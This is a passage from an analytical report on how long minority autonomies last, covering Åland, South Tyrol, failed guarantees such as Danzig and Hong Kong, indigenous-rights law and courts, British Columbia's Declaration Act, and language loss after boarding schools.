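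Finland joined NATO in 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and some Finns now see the unfortified Åland archipelago as a weakness. Finland may not station troops or build fortifications on the islands in peacetime, but it may defend them against an attack. Bruun (2026), in *Farväl till vapnen*, reports that the military says it is fully prepared to do so. Peifer (2026), in *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones*, argues for keeping the islands demilitarised. According to Nya Åland's *Professor*, fortifying Åland would improve its defence only marginally and would be a considerable diplomatic burden. Finland's Social Democrats also expressed support for demilitarisation in Ålandstidningen's *SDP står starkt bakom demilitariseringen* (2026).

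A separate treaty of 1940 lets Russia monitor Åland's demilitarisation from a consulate on the islands. Ending that treaty would remove a Russian foothold but also give Moscow a grievance.

The same worries about security have affected the autonomy act. Officials had spent fifteen years preparing a replacement. The draft in Oikeusministeriö's *Ahvenanmaan itsehallintolain uudistaminen* (2026) would have kept the division of powers, developed the language rules, and given Åland more influence over treaties and EU decisions. Finland's finance ministry, Finansministeriet (2026), objected to several provisions, including the financial ones, and advised against taking the bill forward. The reform then fell "precisely at the finish line", Jakobsson wrote that October in *Lagen som föll* (2026). The party Ålands Framtid (2026) had already complained that the work had taken up much of a small administration's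 time and added nothing of substance.

The Finnish government went ahead with only the changes it considered urgent for national security, and Åland objected that important parts were missing (Henriksson 2026, *Efter haveriet*). Under the bill of November 2026, the defence ministry could authorise compulsory purchases of property on Åland that threatens national security. It would need the consent of Åland's government each time, and Åland's parliament must approve the bill, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026). In return, Åland could require people to know Swedish to run a business. The Åland politician Harry Jansson warned that Åland would reject the bill if Finland made it even slightly worse (Smeds 2026, *Harry Jansson*).

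So Åland's veto works well as a defence, but Finland has a veto too. Åland's head of government, Katrin Sjögren, called the loss of the full reform a hard blow (Smeds (2026), in *Lantrådet*). An act that neither side can change alone becomes outdated when they disagree. The delay probably hurts Åland more, since it has 30,000 people to run a whole government.

### South Tyrol: a promise diluted, then repaired

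Italy annexed South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War, although nearly nine in ten of its people spoke German. Mussolini's government closed German schools and brought in Italian workers. Italian speakers made up 3% of the population in 1910 and about a third by 1961.

In September 1946 Austria's foreign minister, Karl Gruber, and Italy's prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, signed a short agreement, which the Allies attached to their peace treaty with Italy. The agreement gave German speakers schools in their own language, the use of German in public offices, fair access to public jobs, and autonomous power to legislate and govern.

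The agreement left the borders of the autonomous territory vague, which let Italy, already a democracy, weaken the guarantee within two years. Its 1948 autonomy statute combined South Tyrol with the larger, Italian-speaking province of Trentino and gave most of the important powers to the joint region. In 1961 German speakers were about 62% of South Tyrol's population but only about 30% of the region's. Italy could therefore say it had granted autonomy even though German speakers could lose every important vote in the region.

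Austria could do little until the Allied occupation ended in 1955. Two years later, some 35,000 South Tyroleans gathered at a castle near Bolzano to demand separation from Trentino. Austria raised the dispute at the UN in 1960, and the General Assembly urged Austria and Italy to negotiate, but the talks stalled. One night in June 1961, militants blew up 37 electricity pylons, many on lines that supplied industry in northern Italy. Bombings and shootings had killed 21 people by the late 1980s, most of them police and soldiers.

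In September 1961 Italy appointed a commission of nineteen to find a solution for South Tyrol. Camera dei deputati's *Modifiche allo Statuto speciale per il Trentino-Alto Adige/Südtirol* (2025), a briefing for Italy's lower house, attributes this to pressure from protests, Austria's appeal and the attacks. The commission's work and further talks with Austria led in 1969 to a package of 137 measures, which South Tyrol's main German-speaking party narrowly voted to accept.

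People still disagree about whether the bombings helped. Silvius Magnago, who led the party for decades, later said they had contributed to a better autonomy. The historian Rolf Steininger argues that they nearly wrecked the negotiations. The commission followed the bombings by three months, but Austria had won its UN resolution less than a year before, so the timing is consistent with either view. In 1967 Italy responded to the violence by blocking Austria's talks on closer ties with the European Community.

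A second statute took effect in 1972 and moved most powers from the region to the two provinces. This time Italy had a reason not to delay, because Austria would declare the dispute closed only after Italy had carried out the package. Austria made that declaration twenty years later, on 11 June 1992. The International Court of Justice then gained jurisdiction over disputes about the 1946 agreement.

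The statute itself contained a smaller version of the same idea. Italy had two years to issue the decrees needed to implement it. If it missed the deadline for schools or historic monuments, the provinces could take over their administration by passing their own laws. Italy's Constitutional Court later called this an effective deterrent. Missing the deadline in other fields carried no penalty, and the court held in 1985 that the deadline was not strict. Nunavut's promise of Inuit employment might have gone better with a clause like the one for schools and monuments, because Inuit would not have had to sue to get something done.

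### Taxes, job quotas and the reform of 2026

South Tyrol receives about nine-tenths of most state taxes collected in the province. An ordinary law can change the financial rules, but only if the national government and the province agree first. During the debt crisis the government nevertheless kept more of the money, and the province went to court. In 2014 they settled on a fixed contribution to the national budget, and Italy confirmed the deal in an exchange of letters with Austria.

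The statute also divides public jobs among the language groups in proportion to their size. In the latest language census, 68.6% of people declared themselves speakers of German, 27.0% of Italian and 4.4% of Ladin, a small Alpine language. Candidates must generally prove that they know both German and Italian. Italian speakers had held the great majority of state jobs around 1970, so the rule corrected a real exclusion. But it forces people from mixed families to choose a group. The politician Alexander Langer refused to declare one, and officials barred him from running for mayor of Bolzano in 1995.

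South Tyrol's autonomy began to erode again after 2001. A constitutional reform that year gave more power to Italy's ordinary regions and was supposed to benefit the special ones too, but the Constitutional Court read the state's new powers broadly and narrowed the province's. In 2022 Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni promised to restore the standard of autonomy that had led Austria to close the dispute in 1992.

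The resulting reform went through four parliamentary votes in ten months, which the responsible minister called a record (Provincia autonoma di Trento (2026)). The Senate gave final approval in May 2026 by 129 votes to none, with 48 abstentions. UnserTirol24's *Kompatscher spricht von „Meilenstein* (2026) reported that the reform took effect on 23 June and restored powers that the court had cut back.

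The bill, *Modifiche allo statuto speciale per il Trentino-Alto Adige/Südtirol* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), removes a clause that subjected provincial laws to the basic rules of national economic and social reforms. It also adds powers over commerce and the local environment, and cuts the residence requirement for voting in provincial elections from four years to two. *La riforma dello statuto di autonomia tra desiderio e realtà* (Denicolò and Pallaver, 2025) describes the bill as a set of selective changes rather than a new statute.

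The biggest change is that Parliament must now seek the agreement of the regional and provincial councils when it amends the statute. Until 2026 the councils could only give an opinion. If they do not agree within sixty days, Parliament can still proceed by the absolute majority that the constitution requires in any case, but it may not reduce the "levels of autonomy already recognised". The councils therefore have no veto, whereas Åland does. According to the lower house's briefing, it is unclear whether this limit applies only when the councils refuse or always, as the government maintains. What counts as a recognised level would presumably be decided by the Constitutional Court, whose rulings made the reform necessary.

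### Three guarantees that failed

Memel, now Klaipėda, was a mostly German-speaking port district that Lithuania seized in 1923. In a 1924 convention, Britain, France, Italy and Japan accepted Lithuanian rule in return for autonomy for the district. Lithuania kept it under martial law for most of the next fourteen years. In 1932 the international court at The Hague upheld Lithuania's dismissal of the head of the local government. In March 1939 Lithuania handed the territory to Germany after Germany threatened to attack, and none of the four guarantors intervened.

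Danzig, now Gdańsk, was a free city that belonged to no state. The League protected it, guaranteed its constitution and kept a commissioner there. About 95% of its people were German. They gave the Nazis a narrow majority in 1933, and the new government suppressed the opposition. The Hague court found some of the government's decrees unconstitutional, and Commissioner Seán Lester protested until the League moved him to another post. Germany annexed the city on the first day of the Second World War.

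In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after its return in 1997. The treaty had no court to settle disputes, and China's legislature kept the final power to interpret Hong Kong's constitution. In 2020 China imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature, and the next year it cut the directly elected seats from half to 20 of 90. Britain declared China in breach and opened a new visa route for many Hong Kong residents, but could do little else. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of China's in 1997 but under 3% by 2020, so China had much less to lose by breaking the treaty.

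### How long autonomies last

Researchers have studied how autonomy affects war much more closely than how long autonomy lasts. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, for example, found in *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015) that autonomy helps prevent a first conflict but often comes too late to stop a second one.

The most encouraging figures come from *The Rise of Regional Authority* (2010), in which Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and Arjan Schakel measured the powers of regional governments in 42 countries, nearly all democracies, from 1950 to 2006. Close to nine in ten of the reforms they recorded increased those powers. But most of these regions were ordinary provinces with no minority that the state might distrust.

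Withdrawing autonomy also carries a risk for governments. In *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* (2015), David Siroky and John Cuffe compared 324 groups in over 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. Groups that had lost autonomy were more likely to seek independence than groups that still had it or had never had it. A rational government would weigh this risk before breaching an autonomy arrangement, but several have withdrawn autonomy anyway.

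| Autonomy | Years in effect | Length | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | 1921– | 105 so far | – |
| South Tyrol, second statute | 1972– | 54 so far | – |
| Danzig | 1920–1939 | 19 | Germany, a dictatorship |
| Memel | 1924–1939 | 15 | Germany, a dictatorship |
| Eritrea | 1952–1962 | 10 | Ethiopia, a monarchy |
| Southern Sudan | 1972–1983 | 11 | Sudan, a dictatorship |
| Kosovo | 1974–1989 | 15 | Serbia, a one-party republic |
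| Jammu and Kashmir | 1950–2019 | 69 | India, a democracy |
| Hong Kong | 1997–2020 | 23 | China, a one-party state |

The seven autonomies that ended lasted a median of 15 years. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the figure is weak evidence about autonomies in general. The end date for Hong Kong is a judgement, because its autonomy remains law. The UN designed Eritrea's autonomy but did nothing when Ethiopia abolished it. Sudan's president broke up the southern region a few years after an American company found oil there, much as the gold rush preceded the loss of the Black Hills.

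### Which safeguards mattered

Austria's involvement as a kin-state helped South Tyrol because Austria had accepted the border. Germany wanted to annex Memel and Danzig, and its involvement there ended their autonomy. A state has little reason to trust a minority whose kin-state may annex the territory where the minority lives. Sweden also gave up its claim to Åland in 1921, but it has rarely had to act for the islands since, so its part in their later success is harder to establish than Austria's in South Tyrol.

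Åland's veto probably prevents open repeal, but South Tyrol's autonomy has lasted without a veto, and a veto is not always enough. India's constitution allowed the repeal of Kashmir's autonomy only on the recommendation of a local assembly that had dissolved in the 1950s. In 2019 India declared that this assembly now meant the state legislature, which was also dissolved, and let the national parliament act in its place. Åland's veto is safer because its parliament is a working body and Finland's president must order an election when dissolving it.

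Control over land and entry protects a people against settlers, and having its own revenue protects it against a gradual loss of funding. Neither protects it against a state determined to override its autonomy. Hong Kong had its own taxes, currency and border controls, and still lost much of its autonomy. South Tyrol's revenue even gives the Italian government a motive to break the agreement, because the province is one of the richest in Italy.

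Democracy and low stakes for the central government explain more of the pattern. Undemocratic governments ended six of the seven autonomies that did not last. Democracy matters partly because it gives small groups allies and votes to trade. South Tyrol's main party has sometimes supported governments with narrow majorities in Rome, and a party of Swedish speakers has sat in most Finnish governments. But Italy was a democracy when it diluted its promise of autonomy for South Tyrol, and so was India when it revoked Kashmir's autonomy. Kashmir is in a disputed border region where the Indian government thought it had much to gain.

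Finland had little to gain from ruling 30,000 islanders directly, so Åland's century of autonomy is weaker evidence that the veto works than it seems. Russia's war has since made the islands more valuable militarily. It would be much stronger evidence if Åland's parliament rejected a security measure that Finland badly wanted and Finland accepted the refusal.

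## International guarantees: ILO Convention 169, the UN Declaration and the courts that apply them

Austria can take Italy to the International Court of Justice over South Tyrol, but hardly any indigenous people has a state that would do the same for it. Since the 1980s indigenous peoples have worked to get their rights written directly into international law, and on paper they have largely succeeded. But the committees and courts that interpret the resulting texts have no police and can do little to a government that ignores them.

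### What Convention 169 requires

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments sit alongside trade unions and employers. It became involved with indigenous peoples because many of them worked under coercion on plantations and in mines. Its first convention on the subject, in 1957, aimed to absorb them into the majority society. The ILO's *Convention (No. 169) concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989) dropped that aim and took effect in 1991.

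A state that ratifies Convention 169 must recognise indigenous peoples' ownership and possession of the land they traditionally occupy. Before passing a law or allowing a mine that may affect them, it must consult them in good faith and try to reach agreement, but it can go ahead without agreement. Moving them off their land normally requires their consent, but a state that can't get consent may still move them after a procedure such as a public inquiry.

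By late 2024, 24 states had ratified the convention, 14 of them in Latin America. Of the countries covered so far, only Norway, Denmark and Brazil are bound by it. Denmark ratified in 1996 and Brazil in 2002, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries*. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Finland have not ratified it. A member state can give notice to leave only during one year in every ten, and the next such year begins in September 2031. A new government therefore can't cancel the convention in its first hundred days, as Victoria's new government plans to do with the state's treaty.

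Governments report to the ILO a year after ratifying the convention and periodically after that. A committee of experts comments on the reports, and unions and employers can respond, as Swartz explains. An indigenous people cannot file a complaint itself, so a union or an employers' organisation must file it. The Inughuit, whom Denmark moved to make room for the base at Thule, filed theirs through a Greenlandic union. In 2001 the ILO declined to call for separate land for them because it regarded Greenland as the territory of a single people. If they had won, the ILO would have issued a recommendation.

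### The UN Declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples on 13 September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against, mainly because of the articles on land and consent. All four had endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2010, but stressed that it was not legally binding.

The Declaration goes further than the convention on land. Indigenous peoples have the right to own and control the land they hold through traditional occupation, and to redress for land that others took without their consent. Redress can mean return of the land, or fair compensation where return is impossible. The Sioux could cite this to support their demand for the return of the Black Hills rather than compensation.

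The UN Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, and on most matters the Assembly can only make recommendations to states. States do not ratify the Declaration as they would a treaty, and it created no committee to hear complaints. Parts of it may still bind states where they restate older treaties or customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory.

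### Whether consent means a veto

The Declaration treats different decisions differently:

| Decision | Standard in the Declaration |
|---|---|
| Moving a people off its land | Not without consent |
| Storing hazardous materials there | Not without consent |
| Military activity there | Consultation, and either agreement or a relevant public interest |
| Laws that may affect the people | Consultation "in order to obtain" consent |
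| Mines, dams and other projects | Consultation "in order to obtain" consent |

Governments that deny a veto rely on the last two rows. A state can consult in order to obtain consent and still not obtain it. The drafting history supports them, because negotiators replaced wording in a 1994 draft that would have let peoples require states to obtain consent before approving a project. The Declaration also lets states limit its rights where this is strictly necessary to protect other people's rights or meet the most compelling needs of a democratic society. The legal argument reflects a political view that an elected government should be able to build a power line that millions of people need.

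Those who do read it as a veto reply that consent means nothing if the state can proceed without it. A people that knows the mine will go ahead anyway can only negotiate compensation, which puts it in much the same position as the chiefs to whom the second Black Hills commission presented a finished text. They also argue that self-determination, which the Declaration recognises, must include the power to refuse. States can expropriate anyone's land, but they have used that power against indigenous peoples far more than against other landowners.

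In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, argued that the Declaration gives indigenous peoples no general veto, but that the more a measure would harm a people, the stronger the presumption that it should not proceed without their consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had already reached a similar result in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), a case about logging and mining on land that belonged to the Saramaka, descendants of people who had escaped slavery. The court required Suriname to consult the Saramaka and obtain their consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

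The text fits Anaya's reading on mines and laws better than the other two. Under his reading, the state still judges how serious the harm is, at least until a court reviews the decision. His reading also doesn't settle who gives consent. For example, elected councils along the planned route of the Coastal GasLink pipeline in northern British Columbia signed agreements with the company, while hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en refused.

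### Sarayaku: from complaint to compliance

The Inter-American Court can issue binding judgments against about twenty states in Latin America and the Caribbean. Individuals and communities cannot sue there directly, but they can complain to the Inter-American Commission, which may refer the case to the Court.

In 1996 Ecuador let an Argentine oil company explore a block that covered about 65% of the territory of Sarayaku, a Kichwa community in the Amazon. The company offered the community money and jobs in return for its consent, but the assembly refused. When exploration crews arrived with soldiers in late 2002, villagers abandoned their fields for months and camped in the forest to block them. The company suspended work in early 2003, leaving behind about 1.4 tonnes of explosives it had placed for seismic tests.

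Sarayaku complained to the commission in December 2003. The commission sent the case to the court in April 2010, and the court ruled for Sarayaku in June 2012, eight and a half years after the complaint.

| What the court ordered | What Ecuador did |
|---|---|
| Pay the community about $1.4 million, including costs | Paid |
| Acknowledge responsibility in public | Ministers apologised in Sarayaku in 2014 |
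| Remove the explosives | Most were still in the ground in 2022 |
| Pass laws to make prior consultation effective | Had not done so by 2022 |

As in Nunavut, the state paid a fixed sum but neglected the duties that required continuing work. Ecuador had also paid the oil company $20 million in 2010 to end the contract, about fourteen times what the community received.

### How many judgments states carry out

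Between 2001 and 2020 the court ruled for indigenous or tribal communities in 13 cases in which land was a central issue. By 2023 it had found full compliance in one of them. This is a demanding test, because a state that has obeyed nine out of ten orders still fails it. Across all subjects, the court had found full compliance in roughly one case in eight, so the compliance record for land judgments is not much worse than for the rest.

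The first case, *Awas Tingni v. Nicaragua* (2001), is the one that was completed. Nicaragua gave the Mayangna community title to about 73,000 hectares in 2008, and the court closed the case the next year. Settlers have since occupied much of that land.

Some judgments that states have not fully carried out have still achieved more than a count of completed cases would show. In 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Paraguay to return land to the Sawhoyamaxa, who were living beside a road next to a ranch on their former territory. Paraguay missed the three-year deadline. In 2013 the community moved onto the ranch, and in 2014 Paraguay's congress expropriated 14,404 hectares for them. The judgment probably made it harder to evict them and easier for congress to act.

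A comparable court in Africa ruled in 2017 that Kenya had wrongly evicted the Ogiek from the Mau forest, and in 2022 it ordered Kenya to compensate them and grant them collective title. Kenyan authorities evicted hundreds more Ogiek in November 2023.

Governments can also retaliate against the bodies that oversee these guarantees, and those bodies are weaker when they depend on the same governments for money. In April 2011 the Inter-American Commission asked Brazil to halt the Belo Monte dam in the Amazon until it had consulted the peoples affected. Brazil withdrew its ambassador to the Organization of American States, the commission's parent body, and withheld its contribution to the budget. By July the commission had dropped the request to stop construction.

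### The Tagaeri and Taromenane

Two related peoples who avoid outsiders, the Tagaeri and Taromenane, live in and around Yasuní National Park in eastern Ecuador. In 1999 Ecuador created a zone for them that was closed to oil and logging, and in 2007 it set the zone's boundaries, which enclose about 758,000 hectares. Oil wells and roads kept spreading around its edges. Outsiders killed members of these groups in 2003, 2006 and 2013. In the 2013 attack, men from the neighbouring Waorani people killed perhaps thirty people and took two young girls, in revenge for the killing of two Waorani elders.

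In March 2025, the Inter-American Court published its judgment against Ecuador, the first by an international court on peoples in voluntary isolation. It found that the zone reserved for these peoples did not match how they use the forest, and that Ecuador had failed to protect them from violence. Ecuador must protect places where they may be present, without waiting for scientific certainty.

The court also ordered Ecuador to carry out the result of an August 2023 referendum, in which 59% of voters chose to leave the oil of Block 43, inside Yasuní, in the ground. Ecuador's Constitutional Court had given the government a year to close operations there, but the government adopted a timetable that ran to 2029. By August 2025 it had closed about ten of 247 wells, all within the previous twelve months. At that pace, closing the rest would take until about 2049.

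### British Columbia's Declaration Act

A legislature can give the Declaration the legal force it lacks by adopting it in domestic law. Bolivia did so in 2007, and Canada's federal parliament passed its own act in 2021. British Columbia has tested this most thoroughly. Its legislature unanimously passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act in November 2019, and two years later it instructed judges to interpret every provincial law consistently with the Declaration, according to Narcity's *How B.C. backdowns on Indigenous law played out*.

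A mining case tested British Columbia's 2019 act on the UN Declaration. The province let prospectors register mineral claims online without consulting the First Nations whose land it was, and the Gitxaała and Ehattesaht sued. In 2023 a trial judge ruled that the constitution required consultation but that the act gave the two nations no remedy. The province had to change its system, and since March 2025 it has consulted First Nations before granting a claim.

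In December 2025 an appeal court went further, holding by two judges to one that the old system was inconsistent with the Declaration and that the 2019 act gave the Declaration "immediate legal effect" in the province. That effect is limited because the Declaration works as an aid to interpretation (Young Anderson's *British Columbia Court of Appeal finds UNDRIP Applicable to Law in BC* (2025)). Judges can find that a law is inconsistent with it and read unclear laws to fit it. McCarthy Tétrault expects new challenges to provincial laws and project approvals, particularly for resource projects (*B.C. Court of Appeal finds mineral tenure regime inconsistent with UNDRIP*).

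Premier David Eby, whose party had passed the act, now wanted to weaken it. In a letter to Indigenous leaders, he complained of an "untenable degree of legal uncertainty", The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. premier says reconciliation won't stop despite DRIPA suspensions* (2026). One of the act's purposes is "to affirm the application of the Declaration to the laws of British Columbia". The government first drafted amendments that replaced this with a reference to its "ongoing processes" of working with Indigenous peoples, paNOW reported. A court can apply the old wording to a statute but could do very little with the new wording.

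On 2 April 2026 Eby proposed instead to suspend key parts of the act for three years, until the Supreme Court of Canada could rule on the province's appeal. First Nations leaders compared the plan to the 1927 law that had kept them out of court, according to Daily Hive's *First Nations threaten legal action against B.C. government*. Eby had a one-seat majority and had made the bill a confidence vote. Joan Phillip, an Indigenous member of his own party, opposed it, and by 19 April he had shelved it. Three days later the opposition introduced a bill to repeal the whole act, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Official Report of Debates (Hansard)* (2026).

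The opposition Conservatives won the election in October. Their leader, Lorne Doerkson, had called repeal his top priority, although polls showed that voters cared most about the cost of living and health care (Waters (2026), in *B.C.’s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*). The new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, has asked the Supreme Court to wait for the repeal in spring 2027, which would leave the court almost nothing to decide (FVN's *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off* (2026)). Robert Phillips of the First Nations Summit is willing to talk but warns of "dire" consequences, including more lawsuits and protests (Depner (2026), in *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson*).

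If First Nations challenge the repeal, Doerkson would consider using the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature override some constitutional rights for five years at a time (Depner (2026), in *Notwithstanding clause an option to override B.C. First Nation legal fight*). The clause would not help against a claim based on treaty or Aboriginal rights, because it applies only to parts of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and section 35, which protects those rights, is outside the Charter.

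All parties voted for the act in 2019, before it was clear what it would require. The party that had introduced it tried to suspend it within four months of a court ruling that made it enforceable. Governments may find international standards easy to adopt partly because they do not expect anyone to enforce them.

### What a norm achieves without an enforcer

International standards can help a people delay projects on its land. More than twenty years after oil crews arrived in Sarayaku, no company has produced oil there. The villagers stopped the work themselves before they complained to anyone abroad, but the case then made it riskier for Ecuador to send in another company. Delay is more useful to a people trying to keep its land than to one trying to recover it, such as the Sawhoyamaxa, who lived beside a road while they waited.

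Publicity has a weaker record. Australia kept its 1998 native title amendments after a UN committee condemned them. Bad publicity probably works better on a company that needs a loan. Since 2012 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to businesses, has required clients to obtain indigenous people's consent in some circumstances, such as when a project would relocate them. It can refuse to lend, a penalty no UN committee can impose.

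Domestic judges have made the fullest use of these texts. In 2004 the Inter-American Commission found that Belize had violated the land rights of Maya villages, but the government did not act on its recommendations. Two villages then sued in Belize's courts. In October 2007 the chief justice ruled for them, citing the commission's report and the UN Declaration, adopted five weeks earlier. Norway's judges used a UN covenant in the Fosen case, and Brazil's cited the Inter-American Court when they rejected the cutoff date.

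How long such a victory lasts depends on the domestic law behind it. The Maya villages won under the property clauses of Belize's constitution, which a government cannot repeal with an ordinary majority. The First Nations of British Columbia won the right to consultation on mineral claims under Canada's constitution, but their gains of December 2025 rest on a provincial statute. If the province repeals that statute in the spring, they could lose those gains but would keep the right to consultation.

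## Whether cultures survived inside protected territories

In 2019 the three federally recognised Cherokee tribes declared a state of emergency over their language. Together they had several hundred thousand citizens, but only about 2,000 people spoke Cherokee fluently, most of them elderly. The Cherokee Nation had its own courts and a large budget, and Oklahoma's judges soon recognised its reservation under *McGirt*. The Eastern Band, which pays its members a share of its casino profits, had around 200 speakers.

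Māori are in almost the reverse position, since they own about 5% of New Zealand but the number of people who speak their language is rising. So a people can keep its land and lose much of its way of life, or the other way round. Most of the evidence concerns language, because censuses count speakers. Language is an imperfect measure of cultural survival, since a people can lose its language and still be a people, as most Cherokees would say of themselves.

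### Schools meant to end a culture

Between 1819 and 1969 the United States ran or funded boarding schools for Native children. Staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names and punished them for speaking their own languages. Bryan Newland, an assistant interior secretary, led the official investigation. His report, *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report Volume II* (2024), lists 417 schools in 37 states or then-territories. The investigators also found 1,025 other institutions with similar aims, according to the extract in Turtle Talk's *Assistant Secretary Releases Volume II of the Boarding School Report* (2024).

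At least 973 children died at the federal schools, and the Interior Department acknowledges that the actual number is higher (Anchorage Daily News, *At least 31 Alaska Native children died in federal boarding schools*, 2024). Later that year The Washington Post counted about 3,100 deaths. The Navajo lost more children than any other people, with 135 known deaths, according to *Indian boarding school investigation puts billion-dollar figure on genocidal policy* (2024). These counts don't give a death rate, because nobody knows how many children attended. The investigators identified 18,624 students by name, which is certainly only part of the total, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Investigation Finds At Least 973 Children Died*.

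The schools also helped the government take tribal land. In the first volume, published in 2022, Newland described assimilation and dispossession as twin aims of federal policy, and added that the government may have paid for some schools with money it held in trust for tribes.

Canada's government and churches sent about 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children to residential schools, the last of which closed in the 1990s. Archivists have documented more than 4,000 deaths, and in 2015 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the system "cultural genocide". Former pupils sued, and in 2006 Canada agreed to pay each survivor 10,000 Canadian dollars for the first year at a school and 3,000 for each further year, with more for those who could show abuse.

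Norway's assimilation policy, officially called Norwegianisation, lasted from the mid-nineteenth century until 1963. State boarding schools banned the languages of the Sámi and of the Kven, a minority of Finnish origin, and the authorities forcibly moved whole villages, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway truth commission details country's dark history of assimilation*. Under a 1902 law, the state sold land in Finnmark only to people who could speak, read and write Norwegian, which could keep Sámi families who had not learned Norwegian from owning their farms.

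All three Nordic countries have now held truth commissions:

| | Norway | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | June 2023 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| People heard | More than 760 personal stories, including those of the Kven and other minorities | Nearly 400 Sámi | 270 interviews |
| Official response | Parliament apologised in November 2024 | The prime minister said the state should apologise | The commission's chair urged an apology |

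The Norwegian commission concluded that the state had "committed an injustice" (quoted in International Law Observer, *The Norwegian Truth and Reconciliation Commission's Report*). People who came forward talked most about language, discrimination, school and identity (extracts in Yilmaz and Beaupre 2025, *References to the Words "History" (Historie) and "Historical" (Historisk)*).

Finland never had a law that required schools to use only Finnish, but staff still punished children for speaking Sámi. Hannele Pokka, the Finnish commission's chair, called assimilation in schools and dormitories an "unwritten practice" when handing over the report (Pokka (2025), in *It is time to right the wrongs and injustices*). Because there was no statute to repeal, it is harder to say when the practice ended.

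Säfvelin (2026), in *Sanningskommissionen*, reports that the Swedish commission held the state responsible for land losses, forced relocation, language loss and discrimination. Its chair, Lena Nyberg, was angriest about the treatment of children sent to boarding schools and workhouses, who have still not received an apology. Arvidsson (2026), in *The Swedish Commission closes the Nordic Sami reconciliation initiatives*, also stresses that Nyberg considers an apology urgent because many of the former pupils are old.

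The commissions dealt more easily with the past than with land. Norway's had no power over compensation or open legal disputes such as Fosen. Sweden's made more than 70 proposals but left out hunting and fishing rights in the herding areas, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsin totuuskomissio* (2026). That question had gone to a separate committee, which was dissolved before it could propose anything. Finland's commission did call for the state to ratify ILO Convention 169 and for new laws on forestry, herding and salmon fishing. But Kortekangas's *Finland's promise to the Sámi* reported that the parliamentary group meant to follow up the commission's 68 proposals had no Sámi members at the time. Helga West, a Sámi researcher, told CBC in 2023 that the Sámi already knew what had happened to them and that listening alone was "not enough".

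Norway has gone furthest. When its parliament apologised for past forced assimilation, it also ordered language courses and training for officials, and from 2027 the government must report on its work once every parliamentary term (International IDEA's *Parliament apologises for past forced assimilation policy* (2024)).

### Assimilation without force

Norway's change of policy in 1963 did not end the decline of the Sámi languages. DIIS's *Will Norway's truth and reconciliation process bring change?*, a summary of the Norwegian report, describes an indirect Norwegianisation that continued through the welfare state. Officials wanted equality, which in practice meant the same schools, clinics and broadcasts for everyone, in Norwegian. Sámi parents now have a legal right to language teaching for their children, but many have to fight for it because local officials do not know the right exists.

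Around 1970 the linguist Bernard Spolsky found that about nine in ten Navajo six-year-olds spoke Navajo when they started school. In the early 1990s Paul Platero surveyed 682 children in Navajo preschools, and their teachers judged that 54% spoke only English. The language had survived the harshest decades of the boarding schools, partly because many Navajo children had not attended them, but the share of young children who spoke it then fell by about half in about twenty years. During those years paved roads, wage jobs and television reached most of the reservation. In 1974 Congress also divided land that the Navajo shared with the Hopi, and thousands of Navajos had to move, but most of the reservation was unaffected.

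Forced and voluntary assimilation are hard to separate. Parents whose teachers had hit them for speaking Navajo often spoke English at home to spare their own children the same treatment, so some of the apparently voluntary change was a delayed effect of force.

Migration has a similar effect. Pokka pointed out that most Sámi children in Finland are now born outside the Sámi homeland, while their language rights apply mainly inside it. A protected territory therefore does little to help preserve the language among people who have moved to Helsinki for work.

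People who move away are also more likely to marry outsiders. In a hypothetical group of 100 speakers, 60 marry each other and 40 marry non-speakers, and every couple has two children. The 30 couples of speakers raise 60 children who speak the language. The 40 mixed couples have 80 children. If half of those learn it, the next generation again has 100 speakers. If only a quarter do, it has 80, and at that rate about half the speakers are gone after three generations. However common mixed marriages are, the number of speakers holds steady if half the children of mixed couples learn the language. Intermarriage therefore need not end a language, but it makes the language's survival depend on whether mixed families pass it on at home.

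### Why Greenlandic is safer than Navajo

| Language | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main language of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navajo | 178,000 spoke it at home in 2000 | 169,000 in 2006–2010 | English |
| Inuktut in Nunavut | 76% of Inuit used it most at home in 1996 | 61% in 2011 | Inuktut in the early grades, then English |
| Greenlandic | The language of nearly all Inuit in Greenland in 1950 | Still about 50,000 speakers, close to nine in ten residents | Greenlandic, with Danish for much higher education |
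| Sámi in northern Norway, mostly North Sámi | 19,600 people had a grandparent who spoke it first | 10,500 spoke it first themselves in 1970 | Norwegian, except in a few core municipalities |

The sources count different things, so the rows show little reliably beyond the direction of change. Greenland has no regular language census, so its figures are estimates. The Sámi row comes from one Norwegian census that covered part of the north and asked about three generations at once. It suggests that roughly half the families had stopped using the language. Since the mid-2000s, around 900 to 1,000 pupils a year in Norway have taken North Sámi as their first language at school, and that number has shown little sign of growth or collapse.

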